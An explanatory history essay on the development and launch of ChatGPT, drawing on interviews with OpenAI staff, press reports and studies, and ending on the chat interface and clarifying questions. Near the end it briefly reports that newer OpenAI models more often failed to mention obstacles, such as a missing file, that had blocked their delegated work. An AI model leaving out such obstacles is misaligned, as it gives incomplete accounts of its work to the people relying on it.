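*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) later found limits to using so few examples. It compared ways of turning Meta's Llama 2 into an assistant, using a test with 80 multi-turn tasks. Meta's own 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had gone through full training, beat 70-billion-parameter versions that had received only a few examples in the prompt or simple fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on the Alpaca dataset consistently did better than those trained on LIMA's, and the researchers concluded that for conversation, the quantity of data matters more than its quality.

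Data that contains no dialogue can also make a model better at conversation, as with Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which are single instructions with answers. OpenAI mixed the new conversations for ChatGPT with all the data it had collected for InstructGPT, so it is hard to credit ChatGPT's abilities to the conversations alone.

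## From GPT-4 to the launch of ChatGPT, August to November 2022

OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a combination of instructions and conversations, which came from two separate projects. In the summer of 2022, the instruction project mattered more to the company because customers were already using its models. Schulman told Patel that this project was OpenAI's flagship effort in reinforcement learning. So when GPT-4 finished training that August, OpenAI first fine-tuned it with the methods used for instruction-following models, and interest in the chat project faded.

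### Chat falls out of favour

GPT-4 impressed OpenAI's staff at once. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman recalled that in the model's first week out of training, people could ask it anything and get a fairly sensible answer. He said it also earned a 5, the top mark, on AP Biology, an American university-level exam for school pupils.

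The first fine-tuned versions were also unreliable. Schulman said they occasionally gave amazing answers but hallucinated a lot, and some of their output was "pretty unhinged". They clearly weren't ready for release. Even so, everyone was excited about them, and people "forgot about chat for a little while". Murati similarly told a16z that the company had put ChatGPT "in the rearview mirror".

Schulman and his colleagues kept developing the chat model anyway, and eventually mixed the instruction and chat datasets to get "the best of both worlds". The instruction data has many opening requests, such as asking for a poem about a cat, while the conversations show how to handle follow-ups, such as asking for the poem to be shorter and sadder. Schulman gave no date for the merger, but OpenAI described the mixture in ChatGPT's launch post, so it had combined the datasets by the end of November.

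OpenAI's plans for chat once it had GPT-4 are less clear. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said the company had talked about building a chatbot since before the API, had waited because the models weren't good enough, and originally meant to launch one with GPT-4. Roose's New York Times column *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) cites three people with knowledge of the company who described a similar plan to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it.

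A Forbes article from the same month, which Willison (2025) quotes, reports instead that Altman and his colleagues decided in the autumn of 2022 to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on tools for particular fields. Both reports could be right if OpenAI gave up on the GPT-3.5 chatbot as a product but still expected people to use GPT-4 through some kind of chat page. But the products that staff tried out that autumn suggest a general chatbot was only one option.

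### Two complaints about the API

Turley had joined OpenAI to help with the API. In *Nick Turley* (2025), he told the podcast host Rachitsky that around the time GPT-4 finished training, the company decided to make something for consumers, mainly because of two problems with selling models to developers.

One problem was that changes to a model broke customers' programs. Suppose a shop's program asks a model whether each customer review is positive or negative, and counts the replies that say only "positive". If a new version replies "This review is positive", a person would still understand it, but the program wouldn't count it. OpenAI could keep the old version available for that customer, but then it would learn nothing from the customer about the new one. On a chat page a person reads the replies, so OpenAI can change the model's wording without breaking customers' programs.

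Turley also complained that user feedback reached OpenAI second-hand, through developers. Someone who dislikes the slogans that a writing app suggests may close the app. The developer learns that a customer has left, and OpenAI may not learn even that. In a conversation with OpenAI's own product, the same person might type "shorter, and don't mention the price", and OpenAI could see what was wrong.

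The Playground gave OpenAI some direct contact with users, but it was a page for developers, so it was a poor guide to what other people might want.

### From a meeting bot to something open-ended

To find a consumer product, OpenAI held a hackathon where volunteers experimented with GPT-4 and quickly built prototypes. Turley said everyone's idea was "some flavor of a super assistant". One prototype dialled in to meetings, with the idea that it might eventually help run them, and another was a coding tool. ChatGPT's code is still called SA Server, after "super assistant", although the volunteers wrote it as throwaway code.

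Whenever the team tested one of these specialised tools, people wanted to use it for other things. After a couple of months, the same volunteers decided to release something open-ended and see what the public did with it. The group included a member of the supercomputing team who had once built an iPhone app and a researcher who had written some server software.

Forbes reported more bluntly that the specialised tools failed to catch on inside the company. That is compatible with Turley's account, because a meeting bot hasn't caught on for meetings if people keep trying to use it for something else. The Verge reported that the team debated whether to offer a tool for meetings, writing or coding, and that Schulman argued for keeping the focus broad.

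Rachitsky concluded from Turley's story that ChatGPT came out of a hackathon. The product team and its code did, but the volunteers had been working with GPT-4, and OpenAI released the GPT-3.5 chat model that Schulman's team had spent most of the year on. The separate origins of the product and the model probably explain why the participants remember such different beginnings. Schulman traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, while Turley said on a 2025 OpenAI podcast episode that he didn't think the project had even started weeks before the launch.

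### Why GPT-3.5 went first

OpenAI could have waited and released a chatbot built on GPT-4, which it still expected to launch in January. Kim and Fedus recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for something more polished. Altman said most people at the company didn't think a GPT-3.5 chatbot would be very good, because they had all got used to GPT-4. The people who favoured an early release have given different reasons for it.

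Murati's reason was safety. OpenAI had decided to spend six months making GPT-4 safer and better at doing what users intend, and one of the main ideas was to give ChatGPT to researchers for feedback. Roose's sources similarly said that executives thought an older model could help them collect information to improve the new one. He published this two months after the launch, so it is better supported than any reason that first appeared in later interviews.

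OpenAI could give GPT-4 the same requests that people had typed into ChatGPT, including their attempts to get harmful answers. Rankings of GPT-3.5's answers would be less useful, because GPT-4 makes different mistakes. GPT-4 was due in January, which would have left OpenAI two months at most to collect feedback and train on it, but the release slipped to March.

Turley wanted to learn what people would use an assistant for. He said the team expected to collect its data after the holidays and then shut ChatGPT down. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), he said the experiment was planned to last a month, which was why it was free. A one-month demonstration would have ended around when GPT-4 was due. Altman's launch-day posts, which Willison reproduces, fit Turley's account. Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release".

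Altman later told Stratechery that he had wanted to spare the public a shock by introducing the chat interface first, with a weaker model than GPT-4. He said that releasing GPT-4 and the interface together would have felt to many people like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge can't tell a computer's messages from a person's. His explanation is plausible, but he gave it more than two years after the launch, and on the schedule he described people would have had only a month or two to get used to chat.

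Brockman gave a more practical explanation even later, telling Stratechery in 2026 that he had seen the launch as a way to test the systems for serving a language model to the public before GPT-4 needed them. If his colleagues' forecasts had been right, though, the launch would not have tested those systems very hard.

Roose also reported that OpenAI was motivated by competition, as some executives worried that rival companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. He didn't name the rivals, but the worry was reasonable, since Anthropic had published a paper on its assistant in April and DeepMind had presented Sparrow in September. Forbes likewise linked OpenAI's change of mind to the boom in AI tools that followed Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator.

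The report about rivals relies on anonymous sources, and OpenAI declined to comment or make anyone available for Roose's column. But the same sources also gave the more flattering explanation about feedback, so it is less likely that they were simply trying to embarrass the company. Fear of competitors also helps explain the hurry. Feedback, a gentler introduction and a test of the servers were all reasons to release GPT-3.5 before GPT-4, but none of them required a launch within two weeks. Altman and Turley both recalled that the approaching holidays added some pressure too.

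### Who decided, and when

The participants disagree about who made the decision, and their dates for it range from mid-November to the night before the launch.

| Account | Who decided | When |
|---|---|---|
| Roose, February 2023 | OpenAI's top executives | 13 days before the launch, or 17 November |
| Fedus and Kim in The Verge, December 2024 | Schulman, with Altman also in favour | About two weeks before |
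| Altman in Stratechery, 2025 | Altman, against most people's judgment | Shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November |
| Turley in Rachitsky's podcast, 2025 | The product team, with Turley setting the deadline | Ten days before |
| Mark Chen, a researcher, in OpenAI's podcast, 2025 | Not specified | The night before |

Altman's date is the least likely. Fedus and Kim's colleagues cancelled their Thanksgiving plans to get ChatGPT ready, so they must have known about the launch before the holiday. Altman wasn't sure of the date, but thought it was after Thanksgiving because he remembered coming back from a vacation to find the team ready to launch that day or the next. If they were ready when he returned, someone had already told them to go ahead.

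He may have been thinking of the choice of name. Staff had been calling the product "Chat with GPT-3.5", and Altman recalled replying "Absolutely not" when he heard it. Turley remembered the decision to shorten the name to ChatGPT coming roughly the night before the launch.

The other dates are easier to reconcile. Roose's 13 days and The Verge's two weeks both point to about 17 November. Turley's ten days would begin on 20 November, a Sunday, if he was counting every day. But he may have been counting working days, since there are exactly ten weekdays from 17 to 30 November inclusive. *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky's page introducing the episode, also describes ten days from the decision to Altman's announcement.

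Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, was probably describing a last chance to call off the launch. Companies often make such a check just before a release, and it is consistent with a decision two weeks earlier to prepare for the launch.

It is harder to say whether Schulman or Altman made the final decision. Fedus and Kim, who worked on the model, called Schulman's vote the deciding one. Altman told Stratechery that he finally said "Let's do it" while most people were still doubtful. When Schulman told Patel the history of the project, he didn't claim the decision and said only that his team had been thinking about a public release.

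Schulman and Altman may both have been decisive, in different ways. Schulman led the researchers who had made the model, so his support would have carried weight on whether it was good enough. Altman, as chief executive, could commit the company to a launch. Roose writes that top executives made the decision and an executive then announced it to staff, which suggests that the formal order came from Altman's side. According to The Verge, the two men were pushing for the same thing, since both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

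OpenAI's board seems to have had little part in the launch. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, testified in 2026 that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, Robertson and Lopatto reported from the courtroom. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

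### Two weeks of preparation

Kim told The Verge that most of the system existed by mid-November, but nobody had tested its security vulnerabilities. The team therefore spent much of the two weeks on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find how it can fail. This was a short time for a release that Murati described as a way to make a later model safer, but OpenAI's staff had some reason to think it was enough, because developers had been using similar models through the API for months.

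Turley kept the product small to get feedback as early as possible. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a way to return to past conversations. The team expected people to want this feature, and it was the first one users asked for. Some colleagues asked whether two more weeks of training would produce a better model, but Turley was glad they hadn't waited because they learned so much from the release.

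Many of OpenAI's staff still doubted the model. Murati said that she and her colleagues worried in the week before the launch that it wasn't good enough. Chen said that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, asked it ten tough questions the night before the launch and got acceptable answers to perhaps five.

Chen was recalling a story that had become famous inside OpenAI. He didn't say what the questions were or how GPT-4 would have answered them. A score of five out of ten on questions that a leading AI researcher considers tough is also weak evidence of how well a model can write a polite email or explain a school subject. But the story shows the kind of standard some of OpenAI's leaders were applying on the eve of the launch.

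Brockman told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it." Three years later he told Stratechery that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. Altman and Chen gave similar explanations, and Roose had already reported that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Calling the model two years old was slightly inaccurate, since GPT-3.5 had finished training earlier in 2022, but it shows how old the technology felt to people who had been using GPT-4.

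### What the early testers did

People outside the company had been trying the chat model for some time, and their response was lukewarm. The Verge reports that OpenAI shared the prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and that Turley emailed them all every day to check in. Fedus didn't have exact figures but recalled that about 10% of them used it daily.

That would be about five people. Two of them may have been the startup founders who, as Kim remembered, talked to the model for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw the daily users as a sign that the product might last. A small group of devoted users can be a better sign of that than a large group of mildly interested ones. But friends of OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and a daily email from Turley may have encouraged some of them to keep trying the model.

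Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had about 200 testers for the unreleased ChatGPT and had to pay them to use it. This doesn't match The Verge's figure, or the 30 or 40 friends and family that Schulman mentioned to Manke in April 2023. Brockman may have been describing a separate group of paid testers, since companies rarely pay friends and family to try a product. But he is the only source for such a group, and he was speaking almost four years after the launch, so he may have misremembered. Schulman's estimate is the earliest and is close to The Verge's, so a group of 30 to 50 friends and relatives is well supported.

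Brockman did agree with The Verge's account on the main point. He said you could see signs that people wanted the product if you looked closely, but not from a distance.

### Forecasts and the first users

Before the launch, OpenAI employees guessed in a Slack poll how many people would use ChatGPT. The Verge reports that most predictions were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic.

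The Atlantic described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). If this was the Slack poll, the person who mentioned a million may have done so in conversation without placing a bet. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, ten times the highest bet and at least 20 times what most people in the Slack poll expected. The million counts everyone who had signed up, including those who tried it only once.

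The quiet launch also reflected OpenAI's low expectations for ChatGPT. According to The Atlantic, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise it had happened.

Turley's view of the numbers changed daily. On the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On the second, after a rush of visitors in Japan had crashed the site while the researchers slept, he thought ChatGPT might be popular only with Reddit users there. By the third day he accepted that it was going viral but expected interest to fade, and on the fourth he decided that it would change the world.

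Andrew Mayne, who hosts OpenAI's podcast, remembered Altman telling staff at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would fade. Altman told Stratechery that he had expected ChatGPT to do well, but that nobody had expected it to do as well as it did. Both accounts could be true, but Mayne's suggests that even Altman's optimism was fairly modest.

OpenAI's systems were not ready for so many people. The company ran out of database connections and of the processors that run its models. Brockman recalled that the login system became a major bottleneck, and that engineers hurried to move more efficient code from the company's research side to the public service. When the site was full, visitors saw an apology with a short poem, which Turley thought GPT-3 had written. Altman later said that launching with the weaker model had been lucky, because GPT-4 would have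 attracted even more people than the company could serve.

In December, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users. Altman asked him to delete it because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth, according to two people who saw the exchange and spoke to Roose.

Roose's sources told him that by early February 2023 ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Even if each visit came from a different person, at most about one user in six visited on a given day. About one in ten of the friends and relatives who tested the prototype had used it daily, so the test had given OpenAI a reasonable idea of how often people would come back. It couldn't show how many people would want to try ChatGPT, because OpenAI had invited all the testers.

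## Why ChatGPT succeeded where the same technology in the API had not

OpenAI's staff underestimated how many people would want ChatGPT and struggled to explain its popularity afterwards. In January 2023, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman why ChatGPT had surprised people so much. "I genuinely don't know," he replied, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. He said the model had been in the API for about ten months, and that he had expected someone else to build a chatbot with it.

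Participants have suggested four main explanations for ChatGPT's success. The chat page may have made an existing model easy to use, or training on conversations may have made the model better. ChatGPT was also free, and GPT-3.5 may have been the first model good enough for the public. All four could be partly right, but they predict different results for systems that had only some of ChatGPT's advantages.

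### A model released two days earlier

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is with text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model that OpenAI added to its API on 28 November 2022, two days before it released ChatGPT. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reproduces a Twitter post from 28 November in which Leike discusses the model's limitations.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's documentation to trace how the model was developed. The GPT-3.5 series began with code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and code. OpenAI fine-tuned it to imitate answers that people had written or rated highly, which produced text-davinci-002. To make text-davinci-003, OpenAI added reinforcement learning against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also describes this difference. Text-davinci-003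 is almost certainly the model that Schulman remembered OpenAI releasing "a little before ChatGPT".

Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT both came from GPT-3.5, and OpenAI trained both with RLHF. Murati told a16z that the technology in the API and in ChatGPT was fundamentally the same, except perhaps for the use of RLHF in ChatGPT. Even that difference disappeared two days before ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in the API. Two days is too short to judge how popular text-davinci-003 might have become, but researchers could still compare the quality of the two models' answers.

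Ye and colleagues compared text-davinci-003 with gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI put in the API in March 2023. They used 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, and the two models did about equally well on most of them. The chat model was worse at reading comprehension, labelling parts of speech and identifying how the people and organisations in a text are related. These results support Schulman's remark that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference.

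In one task, the models read a review and judged what the reviewer thought of a particular product feature. The base model, code-davinci-002, got 92.9% of the laptop reviews right without any examples, beating all three of its fine-tuned descendants, although the researchers gave it only 100 reviews. They concluded that RLHF mainly makes a model's responses more human-like and doesn't directly improve its performance. According to The Decoder, Leike had similarly said that people rated text-davinci-003 more highly without it "being fundamentally more capable".

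Tests like these check whether a model picks the right label. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, tested something closer to what a ChatGPT user might ask for. They asked text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, and others checked the statements against Wikipedia. Each model's score was:

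score = average of (supported statements ÷ all statements), over the biographies it wrote

The table shows results from both studies.

| Test, spring 2023 | text-davinci-003 | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in laptop reviews, no examples in the prompt | 83.8% | 85.6% |
| Opinions in laptop reviews, three examples | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| Opinions in restaurant reviews, no examples | 89.5% | 90.7% |
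| Biographies the model agreed to write | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Statements in those biographies that Wikipedia supports | 42.5% | 58.3% |

ChatGPT was much more accurate than text-davinci-003, and it declined to write biographies much more often. Min and colleagues thought declining had probably raised ChatGPT's score, since a model can skip the people it has the least information about. But this accounts for less than half of the gap. Even if text-davinci-003 had declined as often as ChatGPT and skipped only biographies with no supported statements, its score would have risen only to about 49%.

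The researchers sent each model a single request, so neither the chat page nor follow-up questions can explain ChatGPT's lead. The result also fits Schulman's comment to Patel a year later that the earlier model would have been "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat wrapper, but less accurate about facts and its own limits.

The chat model was better in the ways Schulman described, which is some evidence that training on dialogue helped. But according to Heaven, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times between its launch and March 2023, and Ye and colleagues suspected that gpt-3.5-turbo was a smaller model. Either change could have affected the results, so the dialogue data may not explain all of the improvement.

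Meta's BlenderBot 3 was trained on dialogue and was free to use through a chat page, but it didn't become popular. This suggests that none of these features was enough on its own to make a chatbot succeed.

### Chatting in the Playground

Altman says people were already trying to talk to OpenAI's model before ChatGPT gave them a convenient page for it. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), he said the only real businesses he could remember anyone building on GPT-3 sold copywriting. But people loved talking to the model in the Playground, even though it was "terrible at chat". He called this the API's only other "killer use" and said it eventually led OpenAI to build ChatGPT.

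Before ChatGPT, people put up with a bad version of chat in which they had to write the conversation as a script, which is good evidence for the chat format. Altman told Stratechery that developers were already using the model in "larval" versions of the ways people later used ChatGPT. He also said that young people mostly text, so they wouldn't have to learn a new kind of interface.

Altman gave no figures, however, and he was speaking more than two years after ChatGPT's success. Only about one in twelve of the Playground prompts sampled for InstructGPT was a chat. Developers who sign up to try a new model are also more likely than most people to enjoy playing with it. Playground use shows that some people wanted to chat, but OpenAI couldn't have learned from it that hundreds of millions did.

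Some accounts also credit the interface with improvements that came from training. Mayne said on OpenAI's podcast that GPT-3.5 looked like "the same thing" on evaluations, but that OpenAI had added the interface and "made it so you didn't have to prompt as much". A text box with a message history saves people from writing a script, but it doesn't train a model to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 often failed to produce a usable answer when Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts. Putting that model behind a chat page would have hidden the script from users without changing the model.

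Schulman's "decently close" comment therefore supports the interface explanation only for a model like text-davinci-003, which could already follow instructions. By his account, anyone could have had most of ChatGPT's quality by building a chat page around that model. Nobody outside OpenAI had time to do so before 30 November.

### What OpenAI let its customers build

Customers had been able to use earlier GPT-3.5 models for months before ChatGPT launched. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, and Turley told Rachitsky that it was at least six months. If only the model mattered, someone should have built a successful product with it in that time. Altman told Loizos that OpenAI had kept urging people to build products based on dialogue, but "people wouldn't quite do it".

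A LessWrong commenter discussing *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* offered the simpler explanation that OpenAI had long disallowed most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum support this. In one, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a user asks whether a developer may build an open-ended conversational AI. The answer is no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or rely on it for medical or legal advice.

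In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complains that a rule change had barred an application halfway through its development. According to the reply, OpenAI limited chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose" to reduce risks such as false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. This limit would have excluded a bot that would talk about anything, as ChatGPT does, though probably not one that answered questions about a shop's deliveries.

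OpenAI enforced these rules against at least one public chatbot. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, had used GPT-3 to create a character called Samantha, and he let visitors to his site, Project December, design their own characters. One man made a close imitation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the project or shut it down, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool, NDTV reported in 2021. He refused, and the company cut off his access.

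OpenAI relaxed its controls shortly before ChatGPT came out. From 25 October 2022, developers could launch an application without prior approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register it, according to the list of changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, though they still had to follow the company's policies. Even if those policies by then allowed a general chatbot, outside developers had only five weeks to launch one without approval before OpenAI launched its own.

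The API's history is therefore a poor test of whether GPT-3.5 was good enough to succeed without OpenAI's chat page. Developers had the model for months, and Altman may sincerely have encouraged them to use dialogue in their applications. But for most or all of that time, they weren't allowed to offer a general-purpose assistant, which is the product that later succeeded.

### Free, at OpenAI's expense

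Turley thinks people underrate the decision to make ChatGPT free, which he described to Rachitsky as "a big deal". He believes anyone could have built something like ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, and that it would still have taken off if it had been free and had a nice interface, even if the model had not been quite as good.

Price was a bigger obstacle for a developer than for someone trying the model alone. On 29 November 2022, text-davinci-003 cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the same as its predecessor (xguru, 2022). A single answer would cost less than a cent, but a chatbot resends all the earlier messages with each new one, and OpenAI charged for those too.

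Suppose each question is 50 tokens long and each answer is 200. The first exchange uses 250 tokens, the second uses 500 because it includes the first, and the tenth uses 2,500. All ten exchanges together use 13,750 tokens, which cost about 28 cents. A startup that gave away a million such conversations would owe OpenAI $275,000 before it knew whether anyone would pay for the product. OpenAI had to pay only for its own computers, and it was planning a short demonstration.

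This advantage helps explain why OpenAI was the company to launch a free GPT-3.5 chatbot. A commenter on the Altman transcript similarly attributed the excitement about ChatGPT to OpenAI's decision to let anyone use it at the company's expense. The commenter added that Anthropic had trained an extremely similar assistant long before and had used it for research without creating any excitement.

Access had other barriers besides price. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the API when OpenAI (2021) removed its waiting list, which let developers in supported countries sign up and use the Playground immediately. But the Playground was for prototyping software, and a student who wanted help with an essay had little reason to look for it. ChatGPT also had no waiting list, and a visitor could start by typing a question.

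ChatGPT's later growth suggests that small obstacles matter a great deal. Turley told BG2Pod that letting people use ChatGPT without logging in was one of the biggest moments for its growth. He attributed roughly a third of all growth to removing such obstacles, a third to features such as search, and a third to better models. His rough estimates cover the years after the launch, when ChatGPT was already famous, so they don't show how much each factor mattered in the first week.

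Free access let a huge number of people try ChatGPT, but they needed another reason to keep using it. Meta's Galactica was also free, and it lasted three days. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription a few months after ChatGPT's launch because the site kept running out of capacity and Turley wanted a way to turn away less serious users. Subscriptions grew into a large business, which shows that many users valued the product enough to pay for it.

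### Had the model become good enough?

The quality of GPT-3.5 could explain ChatGPT's success. Altman said OpenAI had put off its earlier chatbot plans because the models weren't good enough. He told a Sequoia Capital audience that by the time of GPT-3.5, companies could build a business on the API in perhaps eight categories, up from one. The earlier failures also fit this explanation. Project December ran on the original GPT-3 and never had an audience anywhere near ChatGPT's, though OpenAI also cut the experiment short.

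It is hard to define "good enough" without hindsight. In November 2022, most of OpenAI's staff thought GPT-3.5 was not good enough, and Altman later called it "a model that could barely be coherent". ChatGPT also remained unreliable after the launch. In the biography test, Wikipedia supported about 80% of what ChatGPT wrote about the best-known people but only 16% of what it wrote about the most obscure. Its success despite these errors suggests that the public did not need a dependable source of facts.

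Turley told BG2Pod that ChatGPT was originally "a pretty bad writer" and a bad software engineer, but good enough that people tried to use it for real tasks and got some value from the results. OpenAI could then see what they were attempting and improve the model at those tasks. On this view, a draft email that needs ten minutes of editing is a success, because the user comes back for another. A chat format lowers the standard for a first answer further, since the user can ask for a correction instead of giving up.

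Under this definition, users of GPT-3.5 should have returned with practical tasks much more often than users of GPT-3 if both groups had the same free page. OpenAI could have checked this but never ran the experiment publicly, so the claim that the model had crossed a threshold is plausible but untested.

ChatGPT's popularity probably depended on combining a capable model with easy, free access, judging by the two systems most like it. BlenderBot 3 had a free chat page and was trained on conversations, but its model was probably weaker, and the public rejected it. The GPT-3.5 instruction models were good, but OpenAI charged for them and kept them on a page for developers, where few other people came across them. Training on dialogue made ChatGPT's answers more accurate and its limits clearer, but Schulman's own estimate suggests that a chatbot without that training would have been nearly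 as good.

### Is chat the right interface?

Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Rachitsky in an August 2025 interview, recorded the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, that he thinks chat isn't the best way to use AI in the long run. Chat could still have helped ChatGPT succeed in 2022.

He said people should be able to use natural language with software because it is the most natural way for them to communicate, and he expects it to last. But he described chat as just "the simplest way to ship at the time". He was baffled by how well it took off, and even more so that many companies copied it instead of trying something else. He finds it "really limiting" to assume that people and AI must take turns sending messages.

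Turley also objects to the idea of a "super assistant", OpenAI's phrase for the original project, because it encourages people to imagine they are talking to a person. GPT-5 was good at building the visible parts of applications, so he saw no reason an AI couldn't create its own interface to suit a task. He likes using the design program Figma and Google Docs directly, and thought it would be almost dystopian to have to use all software through a chatbot. He compared ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-based operating system that came before Windows.

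Rachitsky had raised the subject by describing the opposite view, which he attributed to Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Weil thinks chat is an excellent interface for a superintelligence because people already talk to others of every level of intelligence, from small children to Nobel laureates, without learning a new set of controls. A page of buttons, by contrast, reflects what its designer thought the software could do, and may need replacing when a better model comes out.

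Weil's argument is strong for a technology that changes quickly. It also fits OpenAI's experience in 2022, when people testing its meeting bot and other specialised tools kept wanting to use them for something else. But it mainly supports using natural language, which Turley also wants to keep. People exchange messages with brilliant colleagues, but they also mark up the same document, point at a drawing, or hand over a job and come back when it's finished. Moving a picture slightly to the left is faster with a mouse than by describing the change, however intelligent the model is.

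The two men therefore disagree more about whether taking turns should remain the main way to use language than about language itself. Turley's criticism deserves some weight because he was arguing against the format of his own product. But he was promoting a model that could build interfaces, which gave him a reason to stress what chat couldn't do.

OpenAI has moved furthest from chat in programming. In May 2024, Schulman told Patel that within a year or two, models might carry out a whole coding project instead of suggesting how to write one function. In March 2026, Turley told BG2Pod that many OpenAI engineers never opened the program where they used to write code. They gave the work to Codex, the company's coding agent, which carries out a task over many steps without waiting for a new message after each one. The engineers still write their requests in ordinary language, the part of chat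 Turley expected to survive.

Progress with other kinds of work was slower. Turley said that ChatGPT agent, an earlier attempt at a general agent, had come slightly too early. It could do a few niche jobs, such as moving a company's file server to the cloud, but it failed too often for people to trust it with more. Another feature, Pulse, sent users information they hadn't asked for, but it couldn't yet act on that information, for instance by calling a taxi when the user's plane landed. Turley expected OpenAI to go "beyond pure chatbots pretty fast", but thought most people don't find delegating natural.

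ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time of that interview. By September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That total doesn't separate users who delegate tasks from those who only chat. Codex was still a central product in November 2026, when OpenAI announced new models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two of the company's tests, these models were more likely than their predecessor to fail to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. In a conversation, the user would probably discover the missing file within a message or two, but someone who has delegated an afternoon's work has to rely on the model to mention it.

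## Whether chat models ask clarifying questions

Schulman favored chat partly because he thought a model should sometimes ask what an ambiguous question means. OpenAI tried to train ChatGPT to do this. Leike told Heaven in March 2023 that human raters had judged its replies partly on criteria specific to an assistant, such as "if the user's query isn't clear, it should ask follow-up questions". In the launch post's list of limitations, however, OpenAI wrote that the model would ideally ask such questions but that "our current models usually guess what the user intended."

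The two statements are compatible, because Leike was describing what OpenAI wanted raters to reward and the launch post describes what the model did. OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times between the two statements, but Leike didn't claim that it had learned to ask clarifying questions. The programming conversation in the launch post, where ChatGPT twice asks the user for more information, was therefore not typical.

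OpenAI's example conversations may partly explain why ChatGPT often didn't ask clarifying questions. The trainers who wrote them played both the user and the assistant, so they already knew what the user's questions meant and had to pretend otherwise to write a clarifying question in reply.

### Why comparing replies favours guessing

The rankings that came next probably encouraged guessing. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that models guess instead of asking because labelers compare single replies. A labeler sees a complete answer beside a clarifying question that has not yet helped the user, and never sees how the conversation would have continued. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation.

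#### An illustration: a request with two meanings

Suppose, using invented numbers, 60% of the people who send a certain request mean one thing by it and 40% mean another. An answer to the right meaning is worth 1 and an answer to the wrong one is worth 0. Asking a clarifying question subtracts 0.2, because the user has to read it and reply, but the model then gives the right answer.

| What the person meant | Share of people | Value of guessing the likelier meaning | Value of asking |
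|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier meaning | 60% | 1 | 0.8 |
| The other meaning | 40% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Asking a clarifying question is better on average. But a labeler who has the more likely meaning in mind will prefer a correct answer to a question that delays it. Even a labeler who correctly imagines the rest of the conversation would value the question at only 0.8, less than the correct answer.

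If labelers interpret the request in the same proportions as users, 60% of them will choose the guess, and the reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher than a clarifying question. Rankings don't record how strongly labelers prefer one response, so the guess wins even if the question would be only slightly worse for the majority and much better for everyone else.

Under these assumptions, asking is worthwhile whenever the more likely meaning has less than an 80% chance of being right, but the labelers' choices favour guessing once that chance passes 50%. When the chance is between 50% and 80%, training teaches the model to guess even though users would be better off with a question.

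Labelers who notice that a request has two meanings may prefer a response that asks which one the user meant. OpenAI presumably hoped for this when it asked them to reward questions about unclear requests, but people often don't notice that a sentence has a second meaning.

### Chat models and instruction models compared

An early experiment suggests that ChatGPT's training did little to encourage questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the messages that asked for clarification, acknowledged what the other person had said, or asked that person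 to say more.

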